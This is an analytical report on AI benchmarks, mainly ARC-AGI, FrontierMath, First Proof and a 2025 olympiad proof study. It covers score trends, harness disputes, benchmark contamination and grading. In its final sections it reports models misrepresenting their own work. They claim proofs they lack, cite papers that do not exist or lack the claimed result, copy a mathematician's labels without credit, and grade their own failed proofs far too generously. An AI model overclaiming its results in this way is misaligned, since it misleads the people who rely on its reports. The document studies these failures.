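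Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks take more steps to solve. For example, a task might show several grey shapes and, in a corner, a small key that pairs one hole with red and two holes with blue. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes in each shape and colour the shapes accordingly. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds on average.

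Version 3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, played without instructions. In ls20, one of the public games, the player steers a block around a map. The player finds by experimenting that moving onto a certain tile changes a symbol, and that the exit opens only when this symbol matches the one drawn on the exit. A program that presses keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 tries. The designers aimed for no more than one random win in 10,000 on a level, but they tolerate the higher rate here because the first level is a tutorial.

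The games use no words, numbers or familiar icons. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood and which includes the idea that objects persist and can collide.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the designers paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people to a game, and considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Of the benchmark's 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are reserved for an offline competition, and 55 are "semi-private". The semi-private games could leak because ARC Prize has to send them to AI companies' servers to test frontier models. ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that at least two people solved each game, though a typical person would fail some of them.

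### How fast the scores rose

| Version | Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | – |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| 2 | May 2025 | best frontier models | about 3% | – |
| 2 | 2025 contest | NVIDIA team | 24% | $0.20 a task |
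| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $18,817 |

For its first five years, version 1 seemed to support Chollet's view. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of handmade operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0 to 5 percent in four years even though developers made them far larger, as Chollet noted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). The winner of the 2024 contest scored 53.5 percent, mostly through test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

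OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7 percent. Chollet called this a surprising step and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks, so part of the gain over GPT-4o may come from familiarity with the format.

About 16 months after version 2 was released, a model scored above 90 percent on it. ARC Prize believes that models improved on both early versions partly through training on the format, whether or not the companies intended it. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. Keeping the test puzzles secret does little to prevent this, because they resemble the invented ones. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles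 as grids of numbers, and its reasoning matched numbers to colours using ARC's own code, though nobody had told it the code.

A much smaller model can learn this particular skill with little computing. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation tasks in version 1 and 17 percent of those in version 2. The version 1 tasks are easier than the ones in o3's test. Chollet was evidently right that skill at a task can come from data on that task, so a high score on version 1 is poor evidence of general intelligence.

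The makers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to stop companies from training for the format by making the private games different in kind from the public ones, but there are signs that companies may have done so anyway. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the developer Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness. On a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

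### What the action score counts

Scores on version 3 measure how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower a model's score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A model that finishes each of the first three levels with twice as many actions as people, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25 percent, or 10 percent.

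The best launch score, 0.5 percent, is therefore about what a model would get for matching people on the tutorial levels of four of the 55 games and finishing nothing else. Small differences between scores this low mean little. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 0.37 percent and Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25 percent. In the April edition of ARC Prize's paper, Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50 percent.

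Between March and April, the baseline also changed from the second-best of the ten human players to roughly the median of those who finished the level. The April baseline was easier to match, and models could earn a small bonus for beating it.

Critics object that squaring hides progress and then produces a sudden jump. Suppose successive versions of a model complete every level, using 5, 4, 3 and 2 times as many actions as people and finally the same number. Their scores would be 4, 6, 11, 25 and 100 percent with squaring, and 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 percent without it. Squaring does make early progress look smaller and the last step look larger.

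Chollet has replied that the metric discounts brute-force attempts and rewards a model for solving hard levels rather than tutorials. He also points out that it follows a standard robotics measure, which compares the path a robot takes with the shortest one. That measure doesn't square the ratio, though, so it is a better precedent for counting actions than for squaring the ratio. ARC Prize separately justifies squaring by arguing that half credit would be too generous for a model that takes twice as many actions as a human.

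But the square can't explain most of the rise since March. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times the human median number of actions on a level. On any level the model completes, h/a is therefore at least about 0.2, which makes h/a at most about five times its own square. Unfinished levels count as zero with or without the square. Without it, the best launch score would have been at most about 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, and Astra's 62.7 percent could have been at most about 79 percent (the square root of 0.627). The score would still have risen from under 3 percent to above 60 percent in less than six months.

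The cut-off may hide more than the square does. A model that could finish every level, but with six times as many actions as people, would score zero, the same as a model that never works out what the game is about. ARC Prize correctly calls the effect on scores negligible, because the first model would earn less than 3 percent even without the cut-off. But a forecaster would want to distinguish between the two models, and the share of levels each completed without a cut-off would make that possible.

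### The dispute over the harness

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, and carried only the text of its replies from one turn to the next. It compared this to testing a person who arrives without having heard of the games, and argued that a generally intelligent system would need no special equipment. If someone tunes a harness to the games, the model's score partly measures that person's intelligence.

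ARC Prize had some evidence for this. A group at Duke University built a harness while it could see only three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on a different game the model scored 0 with or without it. The first result also rules out the explanation that models score poorly because they can't read the screen. ARC Prize picked out these two games, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

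OpenAI challenged the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

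OpenAI had an interest in the result, but its explanation is plausible and Chollet largely accepted it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but found that acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also said ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's had. If so, the interface accounts for part of July's gap between 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5.

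The claim in that headline doesn't follow from the numbers, because OpenAI's 38.3 percent is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2 percent is for the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but its later testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set, which fits the paper's description.

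When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
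|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning hardly affected the score. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the difference between 98.4 and 99.9 may be due to chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large for chance to explain. All eight runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

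The Standard result is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models and with scores from earlier in 2026. The adapter result seems fairer for comparing it with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the adapter as proprietary scaffolding that rivals can't use. That is a reason not to rank companies by the 99.9 percent score, but Astra's solutions are still real, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games.

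Other perfect scores from the summer are much weaker evidence. In August, Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the same model reached 100 percent inside NVIDIA's agent system AVO. The 100 percent is for the public games, which anyone can study beforehand, and the 30 percent is for the semi-private ones. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score with GPT-5.6, and 96.4 percent with the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash after it had learned from manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote. The benchmark is meant to measure how a player handles a game it is meeting for the first time, which is no longer the case once the player has a manual.

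ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard and has shown that a harness can score 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. General tools alone achieved little on these games in the spring. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

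### What the low scores were evidence for

Scores on version 1 rose only from 0 to 5 percent between 2020 and 2024. This was a fair test of the forecast that language models would become generally intelligent just by growing larger and training on more text. People who believed that forecast should have expected a larger rise, while Chollet's side expected little. ARC Prize reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. But the low scores didn't show how soon companies would find something else to add, and anyone who concluded from the 5 percent that models were decades from solving such puzzles was proved wrong within the year.

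Version 3's launch scores were less informative. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and it had tested early games on AI systems the previous summer, so optimists and sceptics alike could expect a low first score, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The speed of the later rise was a better test, and some people put their views on record before the result was known. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto extrapolated in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* from GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent and its successor's 7.8 percent, and projected saturation by the end of the year. Astra reached saturation in September, using the adapter.

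No version of ARC-AGI was a strong test of forecasts of automated coding or office work. When the best score on version 3 was still below 1 percent, ARC Prize wrote in its own paper that reasoning models could automate any field in which they had enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. It expected AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. A forecaster who expected AI to take over programming in 2027 could accept every ARC score without changing the date. The disagreement was about whether models could also handle problems nobody had prepared them for.

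Even on that question, version 3 measures only part of what Chollet defined. His definition counts experience, which for a language model includes everything it saw in training. The action score leaves out experience and relies on the games being new. If a company has trained a model on thousands of similar games, the score no longer shows how efficiently the model learns. ARC Prize also chose to use the number of actions as a stand-in for all other resources, including computing. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to $21 a game at most.

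People also compare less favorably with models than the slogan about 100 percent suggests. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and Astra's 62.7 percent was on a different set of games. But ARC Prize itself found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels.

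Critics have accused ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. The charge is understandable, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) both reported o3's success on version 1 and announced version 2. The paper on version 3 describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target".

The charge is mostly wrong for any single version. ARC Prize wrote in advance that, to beat version 3, an AI system has to match human action efficiency on average across private games it has not seen before. When Astra did so, ARC Prize conceded that it "clears this bar" and called the result a step change. Chollet had already written at the time of o3's result that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for AGI, so that caveat was not new in September 2026. The only condition that changed was the harness, and that change helped the models.

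The charge is stronger against the series as a whole. If ARC Prize responds to every success by looking for tasks that models still can't do, no score on an existing version can show that the gap has closed. The series could still count against Chollet's view if designers found it harder each time to invent such tasks, or if models beat each version sooner than the last. Version 1 lasted five years before o3, version 2 lasted 16 months, and version 3 lasted a little over five months on the more generous harness. Part of that acceleration may come from companies paying more attention to the benchmark.

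OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize makes no such claim, and points out that the games in version 3 have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. For its next benchmark, it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to an "ARC-AGI-4" on open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize's testing policy lists only three versions. A test of innovation would be harder to score than a game because it has no exit to reach and no obvious number of human moves to compare with.

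## FrontierMath and First Proof: unpublished mathematics problems

Mathematicians can test models on unfamiliar material by writing new problems, or by using ones they have solved but not yet published, so that the answers are not in any model's training data. Epoch AI collected several hundred such problems in 2024 for a benchmark called FrontierMath. Within 22 months of the benchmark's launch, a model had solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier. Epoch also had to defend its contract with OpenAI and correct or remove 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems. In 2026 a group of university mathematicians posed questions from their own research in a project called First Proof.

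### How Epoch built FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems for FrontierMath, which launched in November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each problem had to be new, with an answer that a computer can check, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. A model can write and run code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares that answer with the correct one.

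A model could guess an answer like "2" without doing any mathematics. FrontierMath therefore uses problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated objects, and reviewers looked for shortcuts. The aim was to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1 percent, so that guessing on 300 problems would yield fewer than three right answers on average.

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 originally had 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to problems an advanced graduate student might explore. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, had 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4, and kept the rest private.

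None of the six models that Epoch tested at the launch solved more than 2 percent of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and thought that, in the near term, only an expert in the area could solve them, or a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as writing that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". Neither remark gives both a date and a score, so nobody can grade them like the survey forecasts, but both suggest that well-informed people expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved by AI for some time.

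*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that benchmarks that check only the answer do not evaluate the reasoning behind it. A model might compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate to the right number without being able to prove that the pattern holds.

### The contract with OpenAI

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

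Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Epoch still had not told its contractors about the funding on 20 December. The post said most of them had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark.

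Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors, who deserved to know who might see their work. He added that the contract had limited what Epoch could say, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The contract explains only part of Epoch's silence, because Epoch's own clarification says it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

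OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions of all the commissioned problems except a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch was still finalising this set in January 2025, so the set could not safeguard the o3 score announced the month before. Confidence in that score depended on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and on OpenAI's statement that it had not used them to guide o3's development at all. The statement also covers ways to inflate a score without training on the benchmark, such as trying several versions of a model on it and releasing the best one. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" because of OpenAI's access.

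Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. It also added a conflict-of-interest statement to the launch announcement. It changed the ownership for a later set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch alone owns. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave Epoch a grant for that set. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath* page on the open problems, anyone may buy access to the programs that check solutions, but so far only OpenAI has.

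### Two scores for o3

Epoch's best result for o3 was 18.7 percent, about 6 percentage points below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's access to the problems could explain the difference, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests other reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing per problem. It also tested o3 on an earlier version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also differed from the version it had announced in December.

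The change of problems could explain the whole gap only if the added problems were much harder. Suppose that the 290 problems include the original 180 and that o3 solved a quarter of those, or 45, in both tests. Epoch's 18.7 percent means about 54 of the 290, so o3 would have solved only 9 of the 110 added problems, or 8 percent. That is possible, but the amount of computing probably mattered too. Epoch stops a model after a set number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In November 2025 it raised this limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Up to that September, no model had reached 25 percent in Epoch's runs, and GPT-5 had the highest score, 24.8 percent.

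The two tests differ in so many ways that the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI benefited from its access. The gap is still too large to ignore when using the December figure as the starting point of a trend.

### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

At launch, Epoch estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the corrections and 7 of the removals were in Tier 4, leaving it with 43 problems.

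The corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The higher scores are weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the old answers would have lost points on problems whose answers changed. Gains on other problems could hide a few such losses.

| Date | Problems in Tier 4 | System | Score |
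|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 48 private, uncorrected | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| late 2025 | 48 private, uncorrected | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| May 2026 | 48 private, uncorrected | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| September 2026 | corrected set | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported the first score, which corresponds to three problems. Other accounts put the best score at Tier 4's launch at about 5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the last score in September 2026. It also reported that Astra had solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Two of the 43 problems are public, so a score of 97.6 percent corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones.

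The last step in the table makes progress look faster than it was. If a model could earn no credit on the 19 faulty problems, even a perfect one would have scored about 62 percent on the original 50. The AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents that assists mathematicians, solved 23 of the 48 private problems, which may have been about three-quarters of the sound ones. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, so the system's developers never saw the problems. But it ran without Epoch's usual limits on computing, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others in the table.

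No plausible correction for these complications would explain the increase from 3 solved problems to 40. On the hardest tier, models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them in about 14 months.

### Sixty-eight conjectures that nobody had settled

Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. AI systems had already solved several. Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because some of the problems were obscure and easy, while others had defeated specialists for decades. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), he chose 68 conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them.

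The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A separate program checks that the proof matches the stated conjecture exactly and makes no extra assumptions. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

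Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce their successes and not their failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems the companies tried or what the attempts cost. Epoch addresses this by fixing the budget and reporting every attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's rate implies about $10,000 per solution.

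A lead of 2 to 0 could easily be luck, but Epoch ran further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Astra settled one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also settled three other conjectures at least once. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

One of the three is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which manage with a smaller maximum. Erdős asked how small the largest number N can be in a set of n numbers, and conjectured that for some fixed c > 0,

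$$N \ge c \cdot 2^{n}$$

The best previous construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for every positive c, some sets have a largest number below c × 2ⁿ. It did this once during the benchmark run itself, but the solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the 3 percent.

The score may understate what models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in an 18-page proof. The Lean version later ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

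Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Forecasters should treat this total separately from the 3 percent figure, which estimates how often one named model succeeds on its own for $300, because the 17 solutions were not produced under a common budget.

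### First Proof

Computers grade both of Epoch's sets. First Proof's founders wanted to test AI systems on ordinary mathematical proofs, which still need human judges. In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in its eleven authors' research. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The authors uploaded encrypted answers and said they would release them on 13 February, about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one with internet search.

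First Proof objects to FrontierMath's format because short, checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Its authors took no funding for the project, and none worked for an AI company during it. Beforehand, they tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI and found that the best public systems struggled with many of them in a single attempt. A company could in principle have seen those questions, since Google keeps such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, but the authors kept the answers private.

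The first batch has no official count of correct solutions because the organisers did not grade the entries. Some proofs were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and it was often unclear how much a person had helped. OpenAI said it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes this as a breach of the rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules, so companies' claims about this batch are best treated as unconfirmed.

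Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests for the second batch themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They accepted only systems built on models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026, and declined offers to test companies' internal models. The four entries were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses by academic teams, at UCLA, at Princeton and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return proofs without human help.

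Thirty specialists graded the 39 proofs returned, with two or three specialists per proof. They saw random animal names in place of the systems' names. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. When a proof contained a gap, the revisions counted as minor and the proof passed if the specialists would trust a competent colleague to repair the gap and would not need to check the repair themselves.

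At least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems. For 2 more, the best attempt needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best single system got 6 or 7 basically right. A C– seems harsh for problems that each took professional mathematicians days to months. Nature reported that the systems did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but the test has no human baseline to support that comparison.

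The organisers had also partly filtered the problems. In April, standard versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had 30 minutes for each candidate problem and solved none of the final ten. The later successes came from systems with more time, more computing power or a better harness, not from a new generation of models. The academic harnesses could improve on the models they used, but at a substantial cost.

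The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Three researchers spent four to five weeks on a problem about random differential equations, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. The problem on which no system made progress had taken the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, or three to four full days.

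Three systems solved a problem related to paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved in a published paper that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the question so that nobody could simply quote the result. All three recognised the connection and adapted his proof. The solutions also had faults that a test of final answers alone would miss. Several copied Schwartz's terminology and even his labels without citing him, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission. In general, the referees found that the systems treated routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

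Human grading is slow because referees have to read every proof each time a new system comes out. First Proof also now accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, companies whose systems it tests. The donations help pay for writing problems and assessing solutions, but not for the editors. The organisers scheduled an informal public round to start on 17 June with two problems, and a third formal batch for August to October 2026.

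### From solved problems to research

FrontierMath results were closer to the forecasts of people who expected fast progress in mathematics. Anyone who thought that parts of Tier 4 would remain unsolved for decades was wrong within 14 months. It is hard to attribute the whole rise in scores to leaked answers or lucky guesses, because systems also proved unpublished results in First Proof and the Erdős set, including a few that nobody had known.

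A forecast that AI will take over research goes beyond what these three tests measure, because they all begin with a question that a person has already stated precisely. The founders of First Proof regard choosing questions and developing the concepts to answer them as most of what matters in modern mathematics, and by the second batch they still had no concrete proposal for testing either. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a key lemma than to prove it.

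Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a Lean proof in a way it can't verify a claim about a new drug or an economic policy, and companies can use this verification to train their models. In a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a high score safely predicts success only on tasks much like those in the benchmark. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer graduate-level science questions to have far larger economic effects than it has had.

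Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests extending First Proof's approach to other fields by using the ways people already judge each other's work. Testers could see whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference or publish an article in a law review. Forecasters who agreed about every FrontierMath score could still disagree sharply about these results.

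## Two sceptical tests of reasoning models in 2025

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. By early 2025, the best of them matched top human entrants on the AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number. Two groups doubted that such scores showed much about reasoning. A team from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT asked models for full proofs, and a team at Apple gave them puzzles made harder by adding one piece at a time. Both reported very poor results. The proof test was sound, though newer models did much better on it within months. The Apple team also observed real failures, but its evidence did not support the conclusion it drew from them.

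### Six proofs, graded by hand

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the hardest American contests for school students. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions were very unlikely to be in the training data. Each model tried each problem four times, with instructions to prove everything and skip no important step.

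The four judges who graded the proofs had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each of the six problems from 0 to 7, so a perfect paper earns 42 points. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote its own, using online forum solutions that the judges had checked. The judges didn't know which model had written each proof, except for five models that the team added later.

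The first six models scored between 0.9 and 2.0 points, less than 5 percent of the maximum. One was OpenAI's o1-pro, whose attempts cost $228. Of the five later models, Grok 3 scored 2.0, o4-mini 8.0, o3 9.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3 and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 12.6, or 30 percent. The four best earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Six problems were enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank models of similar strength.

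The group has given two figures for the best score by a model released before the contest. Petrov and colleagues give about 25 percent, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the group's later paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives just under 5 percent. The name of the tested Gemini version includes the date 25 March, which suggests that it came out shortly after the contest and that the lower figure is right.

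The models almost always claimed to have a proof, whereas people who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it. The only exceptions the judges noted were two attempts by o3 at problem 2. Faulty logic was the most common error. Many proofs checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, and o3-mini often dismissed a decisive step as "trivial". In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find.

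Some failures probably came from training. Developers often reward a model for putting the correct final answer in a box, and the models boxed answers even when a problem required only a proof. Problem 5 was to find every whole number k that makes a certain expression an integer. Alibaba's QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but then rejected this answer and boxed the number 2.

The team also had models grade the proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. A company that relied on this automatic grader would have reported that o3-mini earned almost half of the olympiad's points.

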